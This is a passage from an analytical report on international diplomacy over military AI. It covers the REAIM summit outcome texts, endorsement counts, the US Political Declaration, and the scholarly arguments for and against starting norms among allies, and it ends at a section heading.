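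China supported the 2023 Call to Action, although accounts conflict. The ministers' June letter, the Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2023), names the United States and China among the countries that had joined and cites the Dutch government's official list. Reuters reported the same at the time. The contrary account comes from a Reuters story that the Indian news site ThePrint carried in February 2026. It conflates the first two summits, describing around 60 nations, not including China, as endorsing a "blueprint for action", which was true only of the second summit. Lee's Reuters report from Seoul, *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*, includes China among the supporters of the 2023 text.

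China's endorsement committed it to little. The Government of the Netherlands' page introducing the official list, *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories* (2023), describes the listed countries as wanting responsible AI "higher on the political agenda". A government could support that goal without changing its procurement rules. The endorsement shows that a text begun by two US allies could win Chinese support when it was this general. It became clearer the following year whether China would also accept more detailed commitments.

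### Seoul: the Blueprint for Action

South Korea hosted the second summit on 9 and 10 September 2024. The South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) reports that representatives of more than 90 states attended the ministerial meeting and 61 states supported the resulting Blueprint for Action. The ministry describes the Blueprint as a roadmap for establishing norms. The Call to Action had mostly listed concerns, but the Blueprint set out what "responsible" should mean: complying with international law, keeping humans responsible and accountable, making AI reliable, maintaining appropriate human involvement and making systems easier to explain.

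TRT World's *AI use in military gets endorsement from US, 59 others in Seoul* reports that the Blueprint added language on preventing the use of AI to spread weapons of mass destruction, and The Manila Times (2024) notes a clause on keeping humans in charge of key nuclear weapons decisions. For ordinary military systems, Dutch ministers singled out traceability and data management. These are closer to engineering tasks than anything in the Hague text, since a programmer can build a log that records which data led to which recommendation.

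*Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024) names the United States, Japan, France, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Pakistan and Ukraine among the Blueprint's supporters. China sent a delegation and took part in the ministerial dialogue but chose not to support the text. Roughly 30 attending states made the same choice. About two-thirds of attending states endorsed the Blueprint, compared with roughly three-quarters in The Hague.

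The Blueprint created no fund or staff to carry out its recommendations. RSIS's *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) calls the Blueprint a step forward from the Call to Action but argues that it will achieve nothing for military AI governance unless countries commit resources. The objection is fair, particularly for governments with few specialists. A ministry that has never tested a machine-learning system needs trained people and test data before it can do much with a principle of reliability. The Netherlands had earlier agreed to pay for regional workshops to train officials, but other governments had no duty to contribute.

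### A Coruña: Pathways to Action

The third summit, originally planned for the second half of 2025, took place on 4 and 5 February 2026 in A Coruña, in north-western Spain, after consultations in Geneva, Islamabad and Nairobi. Spain worked with the two earlier hosts as a "troika". Two summits had already agreed on principles, so the Spanish government wanted "concrete, practical, and realistic steps", in the words of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Summit 2026*.

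*REAIM Pathways to Action*, published by the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is closer than either earlier text to a checklist a defence ministry could use. It recommends that ministries include testing requirements in procurement and link each system to the uses for which they have tested it. It also recommends that operators have a structured period of familiarisation before using a system in operations, that forces keep audit trails and have a way to report incidents, and that governments consider arrangements for reviewing and investigating what went wrong. The text encourages each state to designate a national focal point, such as a Chief Responsible AI Officer, to coordinate the work.

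Under the 2026 text, decision-support systems should "support, not replace" human judgement. How much human involvement is appropriate depends on factors including the operation, the system, and the operator's training and fatigue. A tired officer approving dozens of suggested targets in an hour would be hard to reconcile with this part of the text, but it sets no enforceable numerical limit, such as a minimum time for a commander to consider a recommendation.

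The text also introduces several confidence-building measures. States could share how they conduct legal reviews and assess risks, arrange visits to military centres, hold joint tabletop exercises and consider channels for crisis communication. A crisis channel could matter if, for instance, a software fault sent one country's drone over a border and its neighbour had minutes to decide whether this was an attack. These measures are the part of the text with the most obvious value between rivals, who have no joint operations to coordinate but share an interest in avoiding accidents. However, the measures are voluntary, and neither the United States nor China endorsed them.

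A summit text about armed forces now mentions artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks, and artificial superintelligence, which would surpass them. The concern is that capabilities may advance faster than the methods for assessing whether a system is reliable and secure. The summit programme, the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *REAIM Summit 2026* (2026), shows that the opening plenary discussed the same subject, along with AI agents and human control. The summit text supports research on robustness and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, but it offers no rule for a military that acquires a model it cannot yet evaluate.

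The text drops Seoul's language on nuclear decisions and weapons of mass destruction. It is more specific than its predecessors about what to do, but not much firmer about whether anyone must do it, and much of it is weaker than it first appears. States should "conduct" legal reviews and "maintain" audit trails, but they need only "consider" risk assessments before deployment, and the whole list is an invitation to stakeholders "as applicable".

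| Summit | Outcome text | States attending | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | 80 | About 60 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 90 | 61 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 85 | 35 at the summit, 45 on a later list | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

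Of the 85 states attending, 35 endorsed the text at the summit. The total later rose to 45, but even with the extra time it is still well below the 61 that South Korea announced when its summit closed.

### Why states stayed away

Several attendees told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies, and uncertainty about where the relationship was heading, had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. RSIS adds that the delay had cost the process momentum, and mentions the concern in early 2026 that the United States might annex Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO ally.

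Dutch Defence Minister Ruben Brekelmans described governments as caught in a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each would be better off if all accepted limits but fears being the only one to do so. The comparison works best for limits that reduce military advantage. It fits much of the A Coruña text less well, because an army that tests its software properly and trains its operators may fight better. But testing takes time, and a government that expects a war soon may not want to have to justify every shortcut against a list it has publicly endorsed.

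The absence of the United States is hard to explain by the content alone, because legal reviews, training, defined uses and testing throughout a system's life all appear in the Declaration that Washington wrote. Some items, such as incident reporting and crisis communication, go further, but states have wide discretion over them. Just Security links the refusal to a broader change in the US position, which now includes the objection that deciding AI's future at the UN would violate national sovereignty.

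The list published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs omits seven other NATO members: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Poland and Slovakia. None appears to have explained its decision publicly. Finland and Norway, which border Russia, endorsed the text, as did Ukraine, which is at war with Russia. This makes it less likely that Poland and the Baltic states, which border Russia or its ally Belarus, stayed out because they did not want to limit their armed forces. A wish not to differ openly with Washington, on whose protection the eastern members depend heavily, would fit the delegates' account better, but it would not obviously explain why Romania endorsed the text and Slovakia did not. Some absences may also have ordinary causes, such as a small ministry not completing the paperwork.

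These gaps matter for the idea that norms spread outwards from allies. All 32 NATO members remain committed to the alliance's principles, but a quarter of them have not endorsed a later text that covers much of the same ground. Agreement within the alliance did not automatically lead its members to do so, and 21 states with no NATO commitments endorsed the text.

### The Global Commission's five recommendations

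The Dutch government had launched a separate source of advice at the first summit, the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM). GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025) lists Byung-se Yun, a former South Korean foreign minister, as chair and 17 other commissioners, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell, Toby Walsh and Yi Zeng and the political scientist Michael Horowitz. The commissioners serve as independent experts, not government representatives, which freed them to make recommendations that few foreign ministries would. They published their report on 23 September 2025 after about two years' work, and the Dutch prime minister presented it to the UN General Assembly.

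RSIS compared the report's five core recommendations with the A Coruña text and found two of them there.

| The commission's recommendation | What the 2026 text contains |
|---|---|
| Anchor military AI in ethical principles and international law | Taken up, in paragraphs on compliance with the law and accountability |
| Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life | Taken up, mostly through encouragement and not guarantees |
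| Conclude a binding agreement on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | Absent |
| Establish a permanent mechanism for dialogue | Absent, although the text foresees more summits, workshops and exchanges |
| Build a central network of experts to spread knowledge | Absent, although the text supports regional centres, knowledge-sharing hubs and directories of contacts |

The count of two is accurate but slightly oversimplified. The commission wanted policies that "guarantee" human responsibility, while the text only encourages states to draw clear chains of command and consider tools for investigating failures. Conversely, the regional centres and directories would serve some of the functions of a central expert network, without a headquarters to pay for. RSIS attributes the rejection of new permanent bodies to their cost, and the nuclear omission to the reluctance of nuclear-armed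 states to accept conditions. Nuclear-armed France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom endorsed the text without a nuclear clause.

The commission's secretariat, HCSS, takes a more favourable view. Its *GC REAIM at the REAIM 2026 Summit* (2026) presents the text's reference to the report as a direct contribution to policy. The states "take note" of the report, a diplomatic phrase that acknowledges a document without endorsing it. They did adopt "responsible by design", a phrase from the report's title that means building legal and ethical requirements into a system from the first stage of planning. They had little more than four months between publication and the summit to consider the rest of the report.

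The summit texts leave open how to divide responsibility for a military AI system, a practical problem that HCSS was already working on. The day before the summit, it held a workshop with a Canadian research centre on applying a common management chart to military AI. For each stage of a system's life, the chart records who does the work, who answers for it, whom to consult and whom to inform. A ministry filling it in for a target-recognition tool would have to decide, for example, whether the supplier or the army answers for an error introduced by a software update. The exercise could expose a gap in responsibility before an accident happens, and it needs no new international agreement.

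### Whether there will be a fourth summit

The A Coruña text addresses "upcoming REAIM hosts", so its drafters expected the series to continue. But RSIS reported that the summit closed without any indication of another in 2027, and no government appears to have publicly offered to host one since. RSIS argues that, after three outcome documents, a further summit should focus on putting safeguards into practice.

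Some of that work can go ahead without a summit. At A Coruña, UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched a voluntary framework of conduct for companies that make military AI, with Microsoft and Hitachi America among the collaborators (UNIDIR, 2026). The Political Declaration reaches these companies only through their government customers. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, called REAIM's position "an inflection point", and the institute warned against wasting resources on duplicated work as UN processes grow.

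CFR proposes that middle powers, states with diplomatic weight but without the military strength of the United States or China, continue REAIM. They would keep inviting both great powers, however much either took part, and could take over the training and support that the Declaration's members used to provide. Austria, Canada and Portugal, which helped lead the Declaration's working groups, have all endorsed the A Coruña text, so the group would already have some of the experience it needs. The plan would leave a smaller group with more work, which someone would have to fund.

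## The case for starting with allies

The US officials who promoted the Political Declaration saw its mostly friendly first endorsers as a starting point. *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use* (Kahn, 2024) reports that when Washington launched the text in February 2023, a State Department official wanted "not just a NATO buy-in" but support from Asia and Latin America too. That November, Vice President Harris said that "technology with global impact deserves global action", in remarks quoted by The Blaze, a conservative US outlet. Sasha Baker, who then ran policy at the Pentagon, told its news service that the Declaration created a "community for all states" to exchange good practice. A commentary in Lawfare, a US journal on national security law, described how Washington could work with its closest allies to turn its own statement into a shared commitment,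 and so promote norms around the world.

Officials also had a practical reason to begin with willing governments. Madeline Mortelmans, a senior Pentagon official, said after the Declaration's first meeting in March 2024 that the work was "about state practice" and about building states' ability to meet the standards. Her State Department counterpart, Mallory Stewart, valued the chance for governments to discuss their difficulties with one another. Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024), which draws on interviews with both officials, reports that these talks were private, while REAIM includes activists and other outsiders. A defence ministry might well tell friendly governments in private that its target-recognition software had failed a test, but it would probably not do so in front of campaigners or a rival's diplomats.

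Combined with the work of scholars, the officials' case has four premises:

1. A small group of like-minded states can agree faster, and on more, than all states together.
2. What the group agrees and practises becomes the text that later negotiators start from.
3. Outsiders adopt it to protect their reputation, to gain access to markets or to make their own forces safer.
4. Rivals share an interest in avoiding accidental war, so at least some of the rules suit them too.

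If all four claims hold, rules that begin among allies should reach rivals sooner and in a stronger form than rules negotiated with rivals from the start. If only the claims about agreement and drafting hold, the allies will produce a good text, but their rivals will ignore it.

### Why a small group might agree on more

Patrick (2015) argues in *The New "New Multilateralism"* that informal coalitions are fast and flexible, and can take on one manageable piece of a large problem. Coalitions can also control their own growth. In 2003 the United States and a handful of like-minded states started the Proliferation Security Initiative to intercept shipments related to weapons of mass destruction. Other states could join if they endorsed the founders' norms, so the group could expand without renegotiating its purpose.

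Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, gave a reason to expect deeper agreement as well. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, disputes their conclusion but explains the reasoning clearly. Suppose eleven states are ranked from state 1, which wants the strictest limit on some activity, to state 11, which wants the loosest. If the members vote on one limit for everybody, the state in the middle gets its way. That is state 6 if all eleven join, but if only states 1 to 5 join, it is state 3, which wants a stricter limit. The founders can admit the other states later, as they become willing to accept the stricter limit.

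Gilligan objects that this result depends on every member adopting the same limit, which many agreements do not require. The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, for instance, did not require all members to reach the same level of use. In Gilligan's own model, each state can accept its own level, and the trade-off between a broad agreement and a deep one disappears. Leaving out a reluctant state then only loses its contribution. Military AI norms look much like this, since each state judges for itself what testing is "appropriate" under the Declaration. A reluctant member would therefore not oblige the others to test less.

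Supporters of a small start can reply that states still have to agree on a single text, and that a reluctant negotiator may insist on weaker wording. Trade agreements offer some evidence for this view. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a 2021 conference paper, found that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and its successor, the World Trade Organization, were deepest when they had the fewest members, and that their measurable effect eventually vanished as more countries joined. But later members may have differed from the founders in other ways, so growth itself may not be the cause.

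A harder problem is who belongs in the small group. The best-known argument for minilateral cooperation, the journalist Moisés Naím's *Minilateralism* (2009), proposed inviting the smallest number of countries that could have the largest possible effect on a problem, and letting others join later on the same terms. Naím accepted that excluded countries would call this undemocratic, but considered this a minor defect compared with years of deadlock. However, his groups consist of the states that matter most to the problem, whether or not they are allies. For nuclear proliferation he counted 21, including every recognised and de facto nuclear power. A group chosen this way for military AI would surely include China and Russia.

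Such a group would probably have the same disagreements as the CCW, but among fewer states. If so, the allies' advantage comes from being like-minded rather than from being few. Patrick doubts that informal groups do any better than other forums when states strongly disagree. Writing in 2015, he found little concrete evidence that they delivered more than formal organisations did. A forum of the 17 largest emitters of greenhouse gases, for example, had mostly produced summaries of its own discussions.

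### How an allied text becomes the usual one

The Pentagon's phrase "explicit, well-defined uses" spread to NATO's principles and then to the Declaration, and Kenya and Pakistan have endorsed a similar idea in the A Coruña text. Officials who draft under time pressure tend to borrow wording from whoever wrote first. CNAS (2024), a Washington security think tank, called the Declaration a "blueprint for a growing consensus" and urged the United States to add more of its critical military allies and restore the missing norm on nuclear weapons.

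But a state that dislikes the available text can write another. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the US directive on autonomous weapons, and the political scientist Michael Horowitz warned in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) that disputes over a code of conduct could lead countries to start separate talks, as had arguably happened with rules for cyberspace. Kahn is less worried about having several texts, because she thinks they can reinforce one another if they converge on the same key elements. For example, a Chinese text and an American one would converge if both required an army to test a weapon for its intended use. Sharing the word "responsible" would matter little if one of them required only that AI serve peace.

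### The norm life cycle

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives the standard account of how a norm spreads from a few states to most of them. It divides the life of a norm into three stages, each involving different people and motives.

In the first stage, emergence, campaigners or officials known as norm entrepreneurs persuade some governments that a practice is wrong or that they have a duty to act. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped found what became the Red Cross. He and his colleagues then had to convince commanders that captured medical staff were not spoils of war. Norm entrepreneurs also need an organisation to work through. For military AI, the State Department and the Dutch and South Korean foreign ministries have been both the entrepreneurs and the organisations.

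If enough states accept the norm, it reaches a tipping point and the second stage, the norm cascade, begins. Governments then adopt the norm quickly, often without pressure from their own citizens. States that already follow it praise those that join and criticise those that do not, sometimes adding sanctions or rewards. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest three motives for giving in to this pressure. A government may want legitimacy, including in the eyes of its own people, who compare it with other governments. It may want to belong, or its leaders may want to think well of themselves and have others think well of them.

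In the third stage, internalisation, people follow the norm without debating it. Hardly anyone now argues, for example, that an army may shoot medics. Much of this internalisation happens through professional training, so a generation of officers taught at staff college never to field an untested targeting tool might come to think it absurd to field one.

Women's suffrage spread this way. Campaigners took more than eighty years, from 1848 to 1930, to win the vote in twenty countries, none of which granted it without strong domestic pressure. About 48 more countries followed in the next twenty years, some without such pressure.

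Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively suggest that the tipping point rarely comes before about a third of all states have adopted the norm, and that it matters which states those are. A state is critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state. In the campaign against landmines, their other main example, France and Britain were critical because they produced mines, but a country that neither made nor used them could not have been. About 60 states supported a ban by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. The United States did not sign, so a cascade can happen without every critical state.

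### Counting the endorsers of military AI norms

The United Nations has 193 members, so a third is 65 states. Only 35 states endorsed the text at the A Coruña summit, according to CFR. That is 18% of the members and 30 states short of a third. Spain's later list has 45 states (23%), still 20 short. The Seoul text had 61 supporters (about 32%), and Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, puts the Declaration's endorsers at 60 (about 31%).

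These two texts came closer to the threshold than it may appear. The 60 states that opposed landmines in May 1997 were also only about 32% of the UN's members, which Finnemore and Sikkink treat as roughly a third. By numbers alone, military AI norms had as much support by 2024 as the landmine norm had when it began to spread rapidly, but the next REAIM text attracted fewer states. Governments that skipped it have not necessarily given up the earlier commitments, but a cascade would have brought in new states. Under the hypothesis, a cascade seldom happens before a third of states support a norm, but reaching a third does not guarantee one.

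The lack of support from critical states is a more serious gap. The norms are meant partly to prevent accidents between major armed forces, and it is hard to see how they could do that without the United States, China and Russia. China, Russia and Israel did not back the Seoul text (The Japan Times, 2024), and the United States has since declined to back the A Coruña text. A country with almost no military AI counts towards the third as much as any other, but its promise to test such systems changes very little.

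The content of the norms may also slow their spread. Finnemore and Sikkink review research suggesting that norms spread best if they are clear and specific, and if they protect innocent people from bodily harm when a short causal chain leads to that harm. Campaigners against landmines could show photographs of people whom mines had maimed. A missing audit trail provides no such images, and many steps lie between a badly documented training set and a civilian's death. An advocate of allied norms could answer that exact rules can come later, through working groups like those the Declaration's members planned, since women's suffrage spread before any global body had written it into its rules. But whether women may vote is a yes-or-no question, unlike whether an army's testing is "appropriate".

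### What outsiders stand to gain

Reputation should matter most to governments that are unsure of their standing. Finnemore and Sikkink expect such states to take up new norms most eagerly, which would fit a middle power that wants recognition as a responsible user of advanced weapons. It fits a great power less well, especially one that regards the states behind the norm as hostile and would lose little at home by annoying them. The best argument for the State Department official's wish to go beyond NATO is that a rival can more easily dismiss criticism from Washington than from countries whose friendship it wants. Kahn counted 49 endorsers by January 2024, including Malawi and Singapore, from all five UN regional groups.

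For market access, the closest model in the literature comes from finance. The Financial Action Task Force, a group of governments that sets standards against money laundering, had 36 members when Patrick wrote. It publicly identifies which jurisdictions cooperate and which do not, and he thought a similar seal of approval might work for cyberspace. Military AI has no such seal, because NATO has never published the certification standard it planned. Even if it did, Chinese and Russian arms makers would have few sales to lose, because they sell little to NATO members. Sales to third countries could still give them an incentive. If an army in the Gulf or South-East Asia asked every bidder for a test report in the NATO form, a Chinese exporter would have a commercial reason to produce one.

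An army's own safety is the most plausible of the three motives, because armed forces want weapons that work whether or not they like the allies. Scharre and Horowitz point out that good testing takes longer but produces more effective systems, and in peacetime the delay does little harm. An outsider could therefore copy allied testing methods out of self-interest, even if it endorsed none of the allies' norms.

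A rival whose AI is safer may also be more dangerous in battle. Scharre and Horowitz raise this objection to their own proposals and do not claim to have settled it. A government has to weigh the danger of an enemy having reliable AI against the danger that an enemy's unreliable AI might start a war by mistake. They suggest limiting what governments share with rivals. The United States already encourages other countries to hold strict legal reviews of weapons without showing them its own, and it could describe how it organises tests while keeping the technical results secret. Horowitz would prefer to share something like the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, which make the weapon safer but no more powerful. He concedes that nobody yet knows what the equivalent for AI would be.

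### Why rivals might want some of the same rules

Confidence-building measures are based on the assumption that two states may be willing to fight each other and still both want to avoid a war that neither has chosen. The United States and the Soviet Union reached this view after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The measures they adopted, and later ones elsewhere, were of four kinds: sharing information, admitting observers or inspectors, setting rules for how forces behave when they meet, and limiting how forces prepare or operate.

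AI creates new ways for an accident to look deliberate. If a drone that chooses its own route fires on a foreign patrol boat, the boat's government cannot tell whether a commander ordered the shot, the software followed its instructions in a situation nobody had foreseen, or the software failed. The drone's owner may say it was an accident, but would say the same if the attack were deliberate. Scharre and Horowitz therefore propose an autonomous incidents agreement, based on the 1972 US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. States would notify one another when they send autonomous systems into disputed areas, and would have a channel for asking what a system was doing.

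An agreement like this can also be easier to verify, because anyone nearby can see how a drone behaves even though no outsider can inspect its code. If the rule were that autonomous vessels never fire first, a violation would be visible. Each side would also have a reason to keep the rule if neither wanted a fight.

Allied norms have a smaller part in this theory than their supporters sometimes suggest. Kahn calls the Declaration the most comprehensive confidence-building measure that a group of states has agreed for military AI, but allies such as Canada and Portugal had little need to reassure each other that they would not go to war by accident. Scharre and Horowitz wanted a code with support from the major military powers, and wrote that a statement by like-minded states alone "could still have some value". Outsiders could learn from it what conduct to expect, and officials inside a defence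 ministry could cite it when a commander wants to skip the tests. Kahn adds that measures of this kind accumulate. The Cold War hotline, the naval agreement and the later duty to announce large troop movements each dealt with one part of the danger.

Sceptics can point out that rivals sign such measures and still have incidents, as American and Chinese ships and aircraft did after agreements in 1998 and 2014. Horowitz himself describes the effect of the 1972 agreement as mild. Defenders can reply that even a mild reduction in the risk of war between nuclear powers is worth a good deal of diplomacy. But a statement could do harm if the states that issued it visibly ignored it, because rivals would learn to discount the next one.

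### A game of restraint

A simple game helps show what allied norms can and cannot change. Suppose that two rival armies, A and B, have each built an AI targeting tool. Each can either finish testing its tool before fielding it (restraint) or field it at once (refusing restraint). The table gives the value of each outcome to A. The numbers are invented, and B's values are the same with the roles reversed.

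| | B restrains | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **A refuses** | 3 | 2 |

A does best if both sides test and worst if it tests alone, because B then has a working tool first. Let *p* be the probability, in A's judgement, that B tests. Testing is worth 4*p* to A on average, and not testing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. A therefore has reason to test only if 4*p* is at least 2 + *p*, which requires *p* to be at least 2/3. If A puts the chance at 60%, testing is worth 2.4 and not testing is worth 2.6, so A fields an untested tool even though both armies would prefer that both test.

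Now suppose A can monitor B well enough to notice early if B skips the tests. A then has time to respond, so restraining alone is worth 1 instead of 0. The average value of restraint rises to 1 + 3*p*, and the threshold falls to 1/2, so A now restrains with the same 60% estimate.

The result is different if refusing alone is worth 5, perhaps because the first army to field the tool could win a war before the other caught up. Refusal is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* for every possible value of *p*, so A would refuse even if it were certain that B would restrain itself. This is the prisoner's dilemma that the Dutch defence minister invoked at A Coruña, and better monitoring of the kind just described would not solve it.

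Allied norms can most easily affect beliefs, starting with the rival's. If A and its allies promise to test and B promises nothing, A learns nothing about B, but B may now think it more likely that A will show restraint. If B's estimate passes 2/3, restraint becomes B's better choice, and if A knows this, A can expect B to show restraint too. This works only if B believes the promise and A can tell that B believes it. Published test procedures would help B believe the promise, but the two would probably need to talk for A to know that B does.

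Norms among allies help less with monitoring. The Declaration gives outsiders no right to inspect. Its members could still publish enough about their practice for B to notice if they abandoned it, which would make restraint safer for B. For A to watch B more closely, B would have to agree to share information, or the rules would have to cover behaviour that A can see for itself.

To escape the prisoner's dilemma, the allies would have to make refusal less attractive. If criticism and lost sales reduced B's payoff by 2 points whenever it refused alone, that payoff would fall from 5 to 3 and the original threshold of 2/3 would return. But if a government expects to win a war by moving first, disapproval from the countries it expects to fight is unlikely to deter it.

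Another possibility fits the contents of the Declaration best. An untested tool may be worth so little in combat, or be so likely to hit its owner's troops, that A gets 2.5 from testing even when B does not test. A then does better by restraining than by refusing whatever B does, getting 4 instead of 3 if B restrains and 2.5 instead of 2 if B does not. Allies could help a rival discover this by publishing what went wrong in their own trials. The rival would then have reason to test its tools properly even if it never endorsed the allies' text.

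## The case that allied norms harden blocs

Critics of starting with allies expect a rival to read an allied promise as a list of who is on the other side, while supporters assume the rival will expect better conduct from the allies. The critics make four independent arguments, about who drafts the norms, what the word "responsible" is used to excuse, how a closer alliance looks from outside, and what the excluded states build for themselves.

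### Who writes the text

Any state may endorse the Political Declaration, but outsiders had no part in writing the first version. The European Leadership Network, a security think tank, says the United States unveiled it on the last day of the Hague summit and probably surprised the organisers. Even Depp (2023), who supported the text, treated it in *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral* as a unilateral American statement that still needed allies. The United States and its allies then revised it and invited other governments to join. States that joined could help refine the ten measures only after accepting all of them.

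Endorsement therefore requires a rival to accept both the rules and the United States as their author. Promising to test software is easy, since a competent army would do so anyway. Accepting American authorship of rules for its own army is much harder, and a government may refuse a text for that reason alone, even if it could live with the contents.

China's position seems to fit this pattern. In *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security*, its 2025 submission to the UN, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asks that humans bear final responsibility, that military AI comply with humanitarian law, and that states assess risks in advance and train their personnel. Nearly all of these requests have close counterparts in the Declaration. Yet the ministry mentions neither the Declaration nor REAIM, and offers instead to discuss China's own concept of a "people-centered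 approach". The United States may have behaved similarly in 2026, when it declined an A Coruña text that repeats much of what American officials had written.

Authorship alone cannot explain China's choices, however. Two US allies initiated the Hague text, and China endorsed it. The Seoul summit had a wider set of hosts (the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* lists Kenya and Singapore among them), but China did not endorse its text. The Hague text committed states to very little, and authorship may matter more when a text requires them to give something up.

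### China's objections

Chinese scholars were suspicious of allied norms from the start. 朱 and 苏 (2023) argued in *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向*, part of a Tsinghua University research series, that the United States and Europe were using "soft rules" to build an advantage while others debated whether to ban autonomous weapons or agree on good practice.

Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, has given the fullest public explanation of China's refusal to join the declaration at A Coruña. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarises his article. Beijing Daily is a Communist Party newspaper, so Jin is unlikely to contradict the government, but he does not speak for it. He writes that China doubts vague phrases such as "responsible use" and sees nothing in the text to offset the lead of states that moved early. He argues that the framework could entrench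 Western dominance and limit the technological independence of developing countries. He also accuses the United States of preferring "small-circle" rules among allies to rules written with China. He acknowledges another motive, which is that China is catching up quickly in military AI and wants to keep its freedom to develop and deploy it.

The complaint that the text is vague is hard to reconcile with the complaint that it is constraining, because a text that could mean anything should not constrain anyone. Both complaints can hold only if somebody else controls the interpretation. If Western governments and newspapers decided in practice which strikes counted as "responsible", they could use the word to embarrass China while excusing its rivals. But "AI for Good", one of China's own principles, is at least as vague, so vagueness can hardly be China's main reason for refusing.

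Jin does not explain the mechanism behind the objection about early movers. One possibility is cost, since an army with plenty of computing power, test ranges and engineers can test every use of every system more cheaply than a newcomer can. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports the UN scientific panel's finding that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. China is behind on this measure, but all other countries together have only about 10%. The burden of testing would therefore fall hardest on poorer states, and money and training would relieve it. The allied texts also do not cap what anyone may build, and a promise to test one's own software does not entrench a lead the way the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did when it recognised five nuclear-armed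 states and asked all other parties to stay without the bomb.

China has a better argument about export controls. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China in October 2022, four months before it presented its Declaration. The Netherlands announced its own restrictions on chip-making machines about three weeks after hosting the Hague summit. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposes exclusive groups and the use of technological monopolies and coercive measures to disrupt AI supply chains.

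The dispute has since spread to scientific conferences. CoinGeek's *Chinese groups push for neutral global AI governance* reports that China's main association of scientists and several other bodies boycotted NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026 because the organisers had refused papers from certain Chinese scholars due to US sanctions. Weeks later, Chinese groups issued a joint document against "exclusive 'small circles'" and "academic barriers".

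That dispute concerned research in general, but sanctions also make military transparency riskier for China than for an American ally. If a Chinese military laboratory published an account of how it tests a targeting tool, the account might identify a university or chip supplier that Washington could then sanction. A Dutch laboratory that published the same information would not run that risk. American officials could answer that they impose controls because of China's military build-up, and that the United States negotiated arms limits with the Soviet Union while restricting Soviet access to Western technology. Controls and agreements can therefore coexist, although Moscow helped write those agreements.

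Some of these objections may also be convenient, since a government that wanted no limits on its military options would have good reason to complain about the forum. Analysts whom Wang consulted in November 2023 thought China was more interested in multilateral discussions than in agreeing to such limits.

### What "responsible use" excuses

According to the legitimation argument, talk of responsible use makes military AI respectable and so helps it spread. The allied texts are mostly about how armed forces should use AI, and leave open whether they should use it for a given task. A defence minister who has endorsed one of these texts can cite it to a worried parliament or to engineers who dislike working on weapons. This lowers resistance to buying military AI, even if nobody checks whether the promised tests took place. NATO's documents give the argument some support, since the alliance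 adopted its principles in a strategy also meant to speed up AI adoption.

Critics differ over how much harm the language does. On the day the United States proposed the Declaration, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) called it a positive signal, but too weak a response to the militarisation of AI. Many civil society groups now reject the whole approach. In June 2026 the Association for Progressive Communications, an international network with many members in the Global South, published *Joint statement; AI-accelerated warfare must stop*, by organisations and individuals. It calls on companies and states to stop supplying AI, including software that only recommends targets, for the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. It argues that "no technical or procedural fixes" can currently prevent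 the lethal consequences. If that is right, the audit trails and operator training in the A Coruña text could do harm by making an unacceptable practice look well supervised.

A Chinese signature would not answer this criticism, because it would give the practice another respectable supporter. Chinese officials already use much the same language as the allies. In Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026), Shen describes military AI as an irreversible trend and attaches importance to its responsible use. At A Coruña, China's delegate said his country would "advance military intelligentization", by which Chinese officials mean building AI into the armed forces. Legitimation may therefore lead to more military AI on both sides, which would harden blocs only indirectly, by giving each side more weapons to fear.

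The size of the effect is doubtful. The Pentagon started Project Maven almost three years before it adopted AI principles, and Israel has used the Gospel without backing the Hague or Seoul texts. Armies that badly want these tools evidently use them without first committing to norms. The argument is more plausible for governments with sceptical voters and for firms that are wary of military work. NATO has presented itself to such firms as an ethical customer.

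### How integration looks from outside

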